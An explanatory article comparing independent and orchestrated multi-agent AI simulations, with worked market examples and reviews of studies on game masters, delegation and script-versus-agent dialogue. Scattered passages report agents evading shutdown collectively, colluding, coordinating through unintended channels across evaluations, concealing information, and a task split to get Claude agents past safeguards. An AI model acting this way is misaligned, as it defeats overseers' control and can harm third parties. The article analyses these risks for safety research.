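# Independent and orchestrated AI agents in simulation, and what each design shows about capability

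## What separates independent agents from an orchestrated system?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer experiment in which several AI agents act in the same setting, such as a town, a market or a software project, while researchers record what happens. Researchers build these experiments in two main ways. Independent agents each have their own goal, memory and view of the setting, and nobody assigns them work. In an orchestrated system, one controller, called the orchestrator, plans the task, assigns parts of it to the agents and combines their results. The same language model can power the agents in both designs, but researchers connect the agents differently, which affects what they can conclude from a result. For example, sensible trades in a simulated market could come from ten capable traders, or from one capable planner and ten traders who follow its instructions.

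### From a language model to an agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. On its own it takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing afterwards, which is why *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls such models stateless. An agent is a model plus ordinary software that runs it in a loop, turning its text into actions and bringing the results back as new text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software "scaffolding". Most actions go through tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web search, a code runner or, in a market, a form for placing an order.

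Qi and colleagues describe the full loop. The agent receives an observation and retrieves relevant memories. It reasons about both, plans how to reach its goal and picks an action from the plan. A tool carries out the action and returns a result, and the agent adds the whole episode to its memory before the next observation arrives. Many working agents are simpler. Reid and colleagues point out that the "memory module" is often just the way the software arranges text for the model to read.

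That text is the agent's context, which is everything the model can read when it chooses its next action. The AI company Anthropic includes the system instructions, tools, external data and message history in it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. The prompt grows with every turn of the loop, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. The software then has to drop or condense part of the context, and the agent can no longer read the original text of that part unless a memory store brings it back.

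Keeping agents separate mostly means keeping their contexts separate. Two agents that run on the same model share all their general knowledge, so the information available to them can differ only through their contexts and memories. If both have the same context, they are one agent run twice, apart from the randomness in how models generate text.

The last piece is the shared environment, which is the world, codebase or market that several agents observe and change. Agents can affect one another through it without exchanging messages. For example, a trader who buys the last sack of rice changes what every other trader can do.

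### Five choices inside the word "architecture"

Researchers often speak of a system's architecture as if it were a single switch. It covers at least five decisions, and a designer can make each of them separately:

- Who sets the goals? An orchestrator can hand each agent a sub-task, or each agent can start with an aim of its own and keep it.
- Who sees what? One agent may read everything, or each may read only its own corner.
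- Who decides when each agent acts? A controller can call on agents one by one, a fixed program can give them turns, or they can act whenever they like.
- Who can message whom? The links may all run through a hub, join every pair of agents or not exist at all.
- Who combines the results? An orchestrator can merge and correct the agents' work. In a simulated society there may be nothing to merge, because the state of the world at the end is the result.

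Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by similar features, but also include how specialised the agents are and how long they remember. Those two features can vary freely within either design.

An independent society is decentralised on all five questions, and a strict orchestrated system is centralised on all of them. Most real systems are a mix. One typical case that Reid and colleagues describe is a "collaborative swarm", which has no central control and constant messaging in all directions, but whose members all work on one goal that somebody gave them. Another is a "distributed autonomous task force", in which a company's HR, finance and IT departments each run an agent with a lasting job of its own. The agents' goals can conflict when resources are short, but the company sets the access rules for all of them. The two designs are therefore the ends of a wide range, and two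 systems in the middle of it may have resulted from opposite choices on the five questions.

### A notation, and a trap in it

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, offer a compact way to write a system down. The paper, from Google and MIT, appeared in December 2025, and its authors revised it in 2026. They define an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

where A is the set of agents a₁ to aₙ, E is the environment they share, C is the set of communication links between them, and Ω (omega) is the orchestration policy. The policy settles how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can overrule an agent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next and when to stop.

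Inside the system each agent runs the familiar loop. Write hᵢ(t) for agent i's history at step t, αᵢ(t) for its action and oᵢ(t) for what it observes in return. Then:

- αᵢ(t) = πᵢ(hᵢ(t)): the agent chooses an action on the basis of its history, where πᵢ is its decision rule, in practice the language model.
- oᵢ(t) = E(αᵢ(t)): the environment returns an observation.
- hᵢ(t+1) = hᵢ(t) followed by (αᵢ(t), oᵢ(t)): the software adds both to the history, and cuts the history short when it outgrows the context window.

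Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four multi-agent designs, which differ in C and Ω.

| Design | Links C | Policy Ω | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | {(aᵢ, aggregator) for every i} | synthesis only | Each agent works alone and sends its output to an aggregator, which joins the outputs end to end |
| Centralized | {(orchestrator, aᵢ) for every i} | hierarchical | An orchestrator divides the task, follows progress and checks the work over several rounds |
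| Decentralized | {(aᵢ, aⱼ) for every i ≠ j} | consensus | Every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds |
| Hybrid | the centralized links plus some peer links | hierarchical and lateral | An orchestrator directs, and agents can also consult each other |

With ten working agents, the decentralized design has 90 one-way links, while the centralized and independent designs each have ten, one per worker. The last two are nearly the same star-shaped network with a hub in the middle, so they barely differ in C. They differ mainly in Ω, because the centralized hub directs and checks the workers, while the independent hub only combines their outputs. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is steering what agents do, and a system can have plenty of communication with very little coordination.

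Kim and colleagues use "Independent" in a narrow sense, to mean isolated agents working in parallel. Several agents take on the same task, none can see or message another, and the aggregator neither compares their answers nor takes a vote. They kept the design this bare to measure what parallel work achieves without communication. Independent agents in a shared world, by contrast, can watch each other, bargain, copy, cheat and retaliate. The finding that errors spread most in the Independent design is about unchecked work, so it doesn't directly apply to agents that share a market and can catch each other's mistakes.

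The notation would also have to change to describe a society. Kim and colleagues start every agent's history with the same task specification, s₀, which has no index for the agent, so the formula has no place for a private goal. Each observation is a function of only the agent's own action, but in a market, what a trader sees after placing an order depends on everyone else's orders too. A version for independent agents would give each agent its own starting text, sᵢ, and make its observation depend on the actions of all n agents.

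### Ten traders, twice

In a small hypothetical rice market, five sellers have one sack each and will accept no less than $3, $5, $7, $9 and $11 respectively. Five buyers want one sack each, and their budgets, the most they will pay, are $12, $10, $8, $6 and $4. The gain from a trade is the buyer's budget minus the seller's minimum, whatever price they agree on. The largest possible total gain is $15, which the market reaches when the three buyers with the biggest budgets buy from the three sellers with the lowest minimums and the other four traders don't trade.

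In the orchestrated version, the controller has all ten numbers in its context. It sorts two short lists, finds that any price from $7 to $8 works for the three best pairs, and tells those six traders to deal at $7.50, which they do. The market reaches $15 without any haggling if the controller can sort and subtract and the traders can follow an instruction.

If the ten traders instead run as independent agents, each context contains only one of the ten numbers. The context of the buyer with $12 doesn't show that another trader would sell for $3. That buyer may meet the $11 seller first and settle on $11.50, which leaves both better off. If the other traders happen to meet in the same pattern ($10 with $9, and so on down to $4 with $3), all five pairs trade voluntarily, for a total gain of $5. That is more deals than the controller would have made, but only a third of the total gain.

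The steps of the two runs look like this from the inside:

| Step | What the agents read in the orchestrated run | What the agents read in the independent run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The controller reads the rules, the goal for the whole market and all ten private numbers | Each trader reads the rules, its own goal, its own number and its own holdings |
| Choosing an action | The controller reads its plan and the record so far; each trader reads one instruction | Each trader reads the public offers, any messages to it and its memory of earlier deals |
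| After the action | The controller reads ten reports and decides whether to reassign anyone | Each trader reads the outcome of its own attempt and whatever prices the market publishes |
| End | The controller reads the full record and writes up the result | No trader reads the full record; the researchers' program adds up the trades |

The independent traders can do much better than $5 by shopping around, holding out for a better offer or working out from posted prices what others would accept. The orchestrated run never required these skills. The total also depends on the rules of the market. A public board that lists every offer would probably raise it without making any trader smarter.

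Changing one design choice at a time produces systems between these two. Suppose the controller still picks the pairs but has to ask the traders for their private numbers. If the traders' only goal is to follow instructions, this adds ten questions and ten answers. If each trader also has the goal of getting a good price for itself, the $12 buyer has a reason to answer "$8", and the controller would then be planning from misstated numbers.

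### Before language models

Both designs are much older than the agents now used in them. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line and supposed that each would move unless at least half of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind. Rules like this produced far more separation than any individual had asked for, and he warned that people's motives usually can't be inferred from the overall pattern. Epstein and Axtell (1996), in *Growing Artificial Societies*, produced trade, combat and group formation from agents that followed simple local rules. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, later listed the absence of a central controller among the typical features of such models. His example of what they leave out is the Walrasian auctioneer, an imaginary figure in economic theory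 who adjusts prices until supply meets demand. The controller in the rice market closely resembles this figure. Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems*, describe a similar division in computer science, where their field traditionally split into distributed problem solving, which breaks one problem into parts and assembles the solutions, and multi-agent systems, which deals with agents that have interests of their own. By their test, if every unit sends its perceptions to one central process and takes its actions from it, there is only one agent, however many bodies it has. The orchestrated rice market comes close to being a single agent in this sense, although each trader still runs a small loop of its own.

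### The clock, the rules and the game master

Epstein's condition concerns control over what the agents do, but a program still has to determine the results of their actions. It must decide which acceptance counts when two buyers accept the same $5 offer at the same instant, and whether a payment goes through when a trader with $8 tries to pay $9. In older models, a few lines of fixed code were enough because the agents had only a few possible moves. Language-model agents can attempt anything they can describe in a sentence, so the program also needs a way to respond when, for example, a seller announces that the warehouse has flooded.

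Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, gives such questions to a "game master". The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which one player narrates the world while the others play characters in it. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) make the game master responsible for keeping the state of the world consistent, giving the agents their observations, determining the effects of their actions, and resolving conflicts between those actions. It also advances the clock. The game master is built much like the agents, with a language model and a memory.

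In each step, the game master takes the agents in random order. For each agent, it updates its record of the world and sends the agent the information meant for it. A component that tracks locations, for instance, shows agents their own location but not the others'. The game master then asks for an action, and the agent replies with a sentence about what it is trying to do. The game master turns this attempt into a statement of what actually happened, so "Bob calls Alice" may become a call that Alice never answers. Finally, it updates its records and checks whether the episode is over. If it judges that an agent did not witness an event, it does not tell that agent about it. The library can also run the agents' turns at the same time, which is much faster, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often leads to inconsistencies.

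Concordia uses ordinary code to track "grounded variables", quantities too important to leave to a narrator. The paper's example is money: the game master records what each agent gains or loses and can stop it from spending more than it has. In the second version of the library, described in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), the designer can let the game master's model decide freely, tie it to hard-coded rules or choose any mixture of the two. The designer also chooses an engine that controls when agents act. A simultaneous engine suits a market in which everyone submits orders at once. A sequential engine suits conversation, and the game master may pick who speaks next. An asynchronous engine lets agents act whenever they like, as people do on social media.

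A game master therefore puts some central judgement back into a world of independent agents. In the rice market it could see all ten private numbers, as the controller did. It would not tell the traders what to aim for, and they would still choose their own moves. But if it decides who overheard the flood rumour, or how much rice the flood spoiled, it influences the price. For users who want a good story, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a game master that works as a "narrative director" and gives the villain, but not the hero, advance knowledge of the plot. If the same model also wrote every character's lines, it would be an omniscient simulation, with no separate agents left. A researcher who wants to study the traders can limit the game master's influence by putting the cash, the sacks and the matching of offers into code and leaving it to narrate the rest.

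## Why run many independent agents instead of one orchestrated system?

Independent agents suit researchers who want to know what agents do when nobody is in charge of all of them. The argument for using them rests largely on a prediction that agents built by different companies and working for different people will increasingly deal with one another. People choose an orchestrated system mostly for engineering reasons, when they have one job to finish and want to follow how the agents did it.

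### Many principals, many makers

In the rice market, the controller could read all ten private numbers because they were written into the example. Real buyers and sellers have good reason to keep such numbers to themselves. Each would rather send an agent that hides the number and bargains for its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Nobody then sees all ten requests, so an orchestrated simulation, whose controller does see them all, leaves out what makes the problem hard.

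Even a single agent can have several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator and the end user, and their interests may conflict. Deciding who takes precedence is partly a governance question, so better engineering alone won't settle it. In an orchestrated system, whoever wrote the controller's goal has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

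Independent agents are not always more realistic. A ride-hailing company, for example, matches drivers and passengers centrally, so a simulation with a controller would model it better.

Agents from different makers raise a separate problem. Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to systems in which one organisation configures and deploys every agent, and leave separately governed agents to future work. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers need to test agents with varied partners and opponents. They warn that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of counterparts could become badly overconfident when the stakes are high. Such tests may require rival developers to cooperate, which commercial secrecy makes harder. A simulation whose agents all run on one model can't provide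 the variety these tests need, even if the agents act independently.

### Safety properties that fail to compose

Some properties of a group can't be found by studying its members separately. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a termite colony, which can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to. They also cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A researcher who ran one of those algorithms alone on recorded prices would have missed this, because recorded prices don't react to the algorithm's sales.

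Language-model agents can interact in similar ways. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a group of agents may amplify a false belief as they pass it to one another, even if none of them would spread misinformation on its own. The paper also cites work on Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which rival firms choose how much to produce. In that work, agents learned to divide up the market and earned more than they would have by competing, though no one had told them to collude.

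A property "composes" if a group has it whenever every member has it. For a property P and agents a₁ to aₙ, that means:

P(a₁) and P(a₂) and … and P(aₙ) ⇒ P(the group)

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that many of a group's safety properties cannot be inferred from those of its members. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous capability that none of them has.

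A group of agents can fail in a way that none of its members does, as two hypothetical cases illustrate. Suppose three agents answer questions about the same hospital's patients. The first will reveal a patient's postcode, the second a date of birth and the third the patient's sex, but all three refuse to give a name. Someone who asks all three may be able to work out who the patient is, although no agent broke its rule. Now suppose two agents each accept being switched off, but each also has the job of restarting the other if it stops. An operator who switches them off one at a time never gets both off. Anderson cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can be corrigible individually, meaning that each accepts correction or shutdown, but incorrigible collectively.

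Hammond and colleagues make a stronger claim about alignment, by which they mean that an agent acts according to its principal's values and preferences. They write that even capable, aligned agents with almost identical objectives can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes. A simple case makes this plausible. Two drivers with the same goal of avoiding a collision can swerve to the same side and hit each other, and the damage depends on what is at stake.

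The evidence has become more concrete since that report, which in 2025 called the discussion of group-level goals and capabilities "quite speculative" and gave no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. A year later, Anderson cited real incidents. In one, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, which got the work past Anthropic's safeguards. Because that system had a planner, the fact that a group can behave worse than its members is a reason to test groups of every kind, and not in itself a reason to prefer independent agents. Groups can also do better than their members, since agents that vote or average their answers can correct individual mistakes, as Reid and colleagues note.

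### What developers test

Anderson complained that system cards, the documents in which AI developers report their tests of a new model, contained hardly any multi-agent tests. In the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, he counted only some basic capability tests and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. His count was slightly low, because Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 had already included a multi-agent result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic's corrected scores were 86.57% for the multi-agent system and 83.73% for the best single agent.

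Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, has a section on multi-agent performance. In 166 tasks, the model had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic compared a single agent with a team of five equal agents and with a lead agent that could launch any number of subagents. The team of equals reached a score of 0.6 in half the single agent's time. The lead agent and its subagents took longer than the team to reach that score but achieved the highest final score. Both multi-agent setups used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score.

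The card puts all of this under capabilities, and none of the headings in its chapters on alignment and agentic safety is for a multi-agent test. Judging by that card, Anderson's complaint has become less true of capability but still holds for safety, though one company's card isn't enough to judge the industry. The agents in these tests also shared a single goal, so the scores are little evidence of how the model treats agents with different goals.

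### Working without a planner

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents in a typical orchestrated system as "non-proactive" because they act only when the controller gives them a subtask. They don't have to notice that something needs doing, agree on who will do it or decide whether another agent is reliable. Independent agents have to do all of this, so their behaviour can provide evidence of whether they can.

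The two group designs in Anthropic's September card used the same model and basic tools. In the first, five equal agents each read the full task description, worked on their own copy of the code and could message the others. They had to divide the work among themselves, so this design tested cooperation between equals. In the second, subagents read only what a lead agent told them. Their results depended on how well the lead delegated, so this design tested management.

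Deciding whom to trust may be the hardest of these demands. Reid and colleagues warn that agents struggle to assess one another's competence and tend to accept flawed information. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and a purchasing agent then rush-orders enough material for 105,000 units. A simulation of independent agents could show whether the purchasing agent questions a tenfold jump in demand.

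Training may make this kind of judgement worse. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to work as subagents played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents. If so, the deference that makes a model useful as a subagent could make it less effective when it works independently alongside other agents.

A group's failure is harder to interpret than its success when it has no planner. The agents may lack initiative, or they may be capable but have no good way to communicate. The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's experiments with swarms of equal agents. A researcher can separate the two explanations by keeping the agents the same and improving how they communicate.

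### The case for an orchestrator

Many jobs have one clear objective, and agents with independent goals would get in the way of it. In November 2026, Anthropic demonstrated Claude Fable 5.2 by having it coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The drivers, storage and windows of an operating system have to fit together, so somebody must decide how they connect. Linking every pair of 1,000 agents would take 999,000 one-way links, compared with 1,000 for a hub, although a real swarm doesn't have to use every link.

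An orchestrator usually writes its plan before the work starts. He and colleagues represent the plan as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows without loops. Each box is a subtask for one agent, and each arrow shows that one subtask needs the output of another. They credit central orchestration with coherent plans, clear accountability, explicit data flow and less communication. They take these advantages from earlier work and didn't measure them against a decentralised system, but the graph makes some of them easy to believe. If a final report contains a wrong figure, a person can follow the arrows back to the subtask that produced it, then rerun that subtask and the ones that depend on it. A strange price in a market of independent traders is harder to trace because it may result from a hundred earlier bargains.

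A fixed plan also makes an experiment easier to repeat. The same agents get the same subtasks in the same order, so most of the variation between runs comes from randomness in the models' text. With independent agents, a chance difference in the first conversation can change who meets whom for the rest of the run.

The controller is also a natural place to catch errors. It could compare the forecast of 105,000 units with last year's sales before anyone buys materials. If it passes the number on without checking, it will spread the mistake to everyone who needs the forecast.

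Orchestration can be cheaper than letting a large group of agents talk freely, but it usually costs more than using one agent. In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent sends out subagents to search the web. In 2025, the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. It outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in the company's internal tests. Token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance, so much of the gain may have come from doing more work rather than from how the agents were organised.

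### What the orchestrator cannot see

An orchestrated system is limited by its controller. If the controller splits a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake affects all the work that follows. The other agents are poorly placed to notice because, as Reid et al. point out, they generally don't see the full task. He et al. warn that a language model acting as planner may also misread what the user wants, miss the constraints of a specialised field or make things up. They add that most existing systems show the user only a final answer or at best a simple outline. An orchestrated system can be traceable if someone builds a way to trace it.

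Delegation creates a deeper problem, which economists have studied in human organisations. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares the orchestrator to an employer and its subagents to employees. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), which has information the principal lacks and may have different goals. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

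Economists distinguish two sources of this loss. *Adverse selection* comes from hidden information before the deal, as when the seller of a used car knows it is defective and the buyer doesn't. *Moral hazard* comes from hidden action after the deal, as when an employee slacks off because nobody can see how hard they are working.

The paper illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine. A good find brings the employer $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from 1/3 to 2/3, but the employer can see only the gold, not the effort. A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing from the extra effort and doesn't make it, so the employer can expect:

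1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000 before wages

Now suppose the employer pays a $100 bonus for a good find and nothing otherwise. Hard work raises the worker's expected bonus by $33, so it is worthwhile if the effort costs the worker less than that. The employer can then expect:

2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433

The employer still can't see the effort. The bonus works because it ties the worker's reward to something the employer can see.

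Orchestrated systems arguably have the same structure. Subagents read instructions, documents and tool results that the orchestrator doesn't automatically receive, and showing it everything would take a lot of compute, so it will lack some relevant information. If an orchestrator has a context window of one million tokens and ten subagents each fill a window of the same size, their combined contexts are ten times what the orchestrator can read at once. It could read them in pieces, but models tend to lose information in long contexts, and an orchestrator that reads everything loses much of the benefit of delegating.

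Rauba and colleagues then consider conflicting goals. They cite experiments, many in simulated settings, in which models concealed information or pursued aims nobody had given them. They see this behaviour as a rational response to imperfect monitoring and suggest borrowing remedies from economics, such as audits, reputation systems and rewards tied to outcomes.

The paper contains no experiments of its own. Its argument about hidden information holds for almost any system that delegates, and even a well-meaning subagent can cause agency loss by leaving an important detail out of an honest summary. Its argument about incentives needs more support. The authors answer the objection that language models may not be rational actors by saying that developers train models to optimise an objective. But a model shaped by rewards in training doesn't necessarily seek rewards once it is in use, and it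 is unclear what would serve as a bonus for a subagent that exists for a single task. The authors concede that the idea of a contract is poorly defined for such agents.

Another objection is that better technology could let the orchestrator see everything. They answer that much of a model's computation is hard to interpret even with full access to it, and that monitoring would still take substantial resources.

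Independent agents also have private information, as the rice traders did, but there it is part of what the researcher is studying.

### The trade-offs side by side

The following table compares the two ends of the range.

| | Independent agents | Orchestrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | High for markets and other settings with many principals; low for a project with one manager | High for one organisation with one goal; low where the real participants would keep secrets |
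| Control | The researcher sets the rules and the starting point, and the agents choose the rest | The researcher can set the plan and change it during the run |
| Repeatability | Low, because small early differences can grow | Higher with a fixed plan, although the models' text still varies |
| Cost | Can rise steeply with conversation, and the researcher needs many runs | Fewer messages, plus the cost of planning and checking; usually dearer than a single agent |
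| Error containment | Depends on whether agents check each other; no single planner can mislead them all | One place to catch errors, but the controller's own errors reach everyone |
| Ease of assigning credit | Each agent's choices are its own, but its results depend on what the others did | The record shows who did which subtask, but a worker's skill is hard to separate from the planner's |

### When separate agents are not separate

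Agents that a researcher assumes are independent may not be. Any storage, account or service that two agents share might carry information between them, even if the designer never thought of it as a channel. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately during security tests made contact through an unintended channel and coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although Anderson cautions that many details are still unclear. He also describes a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that instances of Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated across evaluation runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists stricter isolation among the company's new protections for developing and deploying its models.

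Hidden contact matters most for isolated parallel agents, which are supposed to have no contact at all. If ten of them reach the same answer separately, that is much stronger evidence than one agent's answer. If one found the answer and nine copied it, it isn't. Statisticians have a simple formula for the cases in between. When the results of n agents have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean carries about as much information as this number of unrelated results:

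n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten uncorrelated agents, the formula gives 10. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives only 1.8, and increasing the group to 100 agents raises that to just under 2.

Agents' results can be correlated even when the agents have separate contexts and exchange no messages. Copies of one model may share blind spots. Anderson also warns that something in a shared environment, such as a codebase or a popular website, could push many agents towards the same bad behaviour at once.

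In a simulated market or town, the agents are supposed to influence each other, so a thousand agents in one simulation are not a thousand independent observations. To get more independent observations, the researcher has to run the whole simulation again, with no contact between the runs, and count each run as one result.

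## Can one model playing every part stand in for separate agents?

A researcher can simulate a conversation between two characters by having one model read both characters' goals and secrets and write the whole dialogue. This omniscient simulation needs only one call to the model, and the dialogue often reads well. For one class of systems, there is a proof that a single model can do the work of many. But when the characters have something to hide from each other, omniscient simulation can make a model look much better at dealing with others than it is.

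### Three ways to simulate a conversation

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran the founding experiment. They used Sotopia, a test environment for social skills with 40 characters and 90 scenarios. Every character has a personality, an occupation and a secret, and gets a private goal for each scenario. On its turn a character can speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave. The researchers ran the scenarios in three modes:

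- **Script:** one model reads everything about both characters and writes the entire conversation, up to 20 turns, in one go.
- **Agents:** each character has its own agent, which knows that character's goal but not the other's. The two agents take turns.
- **Mindreaders:** two agents again take turns, but each can also read the other's goal and secrets.

The main differences between Script mode and Agents mode are that the script's writer knows everything and controls both characters. Mindreaders mode keeps the agents separate but gives them the writer's knowledge. If the Mindreaders do as well as the script, missing knowledge explains the gap between Script and Agents modes. If they do worse, part of the gap comes from having two agents, each with its own goal and writing one turn at a time.

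The prompts printed in the paper suggest the separation wasn't perfect. The example for Agents mode lists the other character's goal as "Unknown" but includes his secret. The example for Mindreaders mode still tells the agent that nobody else can see its goal, which is false in that mode.

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both now long out of date. They ran 450 simulations per model and mode, with five pairs of characters in each scenario. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10:

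| Model | Agents | Mindreaders | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Access to the other character's mind closed about a third of the gap between Agents and Script for GPT-3.5 and about nine tenths of it for Mixtral.

### Finding a friend and selling a chair

These averages mix two kinds of task that gave different results. In the cooperative task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. In the paper's example, Donovan and Benjamin each know five people, and only Jacob is on both lists. A script writer can see both lists, so it can have Donovan ask about Jacob almost at once, while separate agents have to search. On average, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in Script mode and 39% in Agents mode. The Mindreaders scored about as well as the script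 because they could also read both lists, which together give the answer.

In the competitive task, the characters haggle over goods from Craigslist classified ads. The Mindreaders did significantly worse than the script on this task. Script conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for Agents conversations. The separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

In one Sotopia scenario, for example, a seller wants $100 for an antique chair and a buyer wants to pay $80. A single model writing both parts is given both prices, has no stake in either, and can have the two agree on $90 within a few lines. Those prices are only what the two hope for, and the model can write the deal without working out what either would accept.

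Suppose the seller would actually go down to $85 and the buyer up to $95. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the total gain is $10. A separate seller doesn't know about the $95. Say it thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $70 to $110, and it can name only one price, p. The chance of a sale is (110 − p)/40 and the gain from a sale is p − 85, so the seller expects to gain:

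(p − 85) × (110 − p) / 40

This is highest at p = $97.50. The buyer won't pay that and walks away, so the chair goes unsold even though both agents wanted to trade and neither made a mistake. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains that when the limits are private, neither side knows whether an acceptable price exists, and each has to infer it from the negotiation.

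If each agent can read the other's limit, both know that a deal is possible, but the seller still has a reason to hold out for $95 and the buyer for $85. This conflict over price is probably why shared knowledge was enough to find Jacob but not to close a sale. A single model writing both parts avoids the conflict because it isn't bargaining for either side.

A high deal rate doesn't prove good bargaining either. If the seller won't accept less than $95 and the buyer won't pay more than $85, the right outcome is no sale. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, deliberately includes cases like this, and a model that always writes a deal would fail them. The rates of 94% and 30% don't show which mode was closer to the right number of sales.

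### Training agents on scripts

Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could learn from these seemingly successful scripts. They had GPT-3.5 write scripts for 269 new scenarios, fine-tuned the same model on 1,252 of the resulting conversations, and ran it again in Agents mode. Its overall goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, closing about two thirds of the gap to the script's 8.44.

Most of this improvement came from haggling. The appendix table that splits the scores by task seems to have its cells out of order. If the cells are rearranged to fit the paper's text, the haggling score rose from 2.73 to 7.60, close to the script's 7.75, while the score for finding a mutual friend rose only from 5.86 to 6.00, against 9.78 for the script. The deal rate rose from 30% to 93%. Zhou and colleagues think the model learned the scripts' agreeable style rather than any negotiating skill. It also learned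 to guess names early, which works only for a writer who can see both friend lists. In one example it asked about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom was on the other man's list.

Graduate students who compared pairs of conversations found the scripts much more natural, partly because the separate agents were wordy. After training, the agents' turns shrank to about 15 words, and the preference for scripts was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). With only 30 ratings per comparison, this result is weak evidence that scripts and agent conversations had become equally natural.

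A later test favored separate agents instead. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) generated interviews from 100 job histories with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and asked a model to judge which interview in each pair was less likely to be AI-written. With GPT-4o as both writer and judge, interviews between two separate agents won 49% of their comparisons, and interviews written as a single script won 18%. The separate agents used six times as many tokens, because every call had to include the conversation so far. De Baer and colleagues had told these agents to talk like humans and keep their turns short, which may have helped, and model judges don't always agree with people. How natural a conversation seems may depend as much on the prompts and the judge as on the number of agents.

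### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares separate agents with Script mode on Sotopia scenarios, but its agents are built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On each turn, an agent infers what its partner believes, wants, intends and feels. It then drafts several replies, and three GPT-4o evaluators score them. The paper reports that this method beat Script mode on some measures of dialogue quality. The advantage could come from the inference about the partner or from the extra drafting and scoring.

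The best evidence on current models comes from testing what separate agents do with each other's private information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in three kinds of market. Two or more copies of a model traded with each other, each trying to maximise its own gain. Some agents knew only their own values, others also got a rough hint about the other side (such as whether a profitable deal existed), and others got the other side's exact values. Giving agents the exact values is close to Mindreaders mode.

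One of the markets works like the chair sale, with one buyer, one seller and one item. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange four messages, exact values raised their agreement rate from 70% with a hint to 93.3%. But the deals became lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues measure balance with a score based on the Nash product, a standard tool in bargaining theory:

W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

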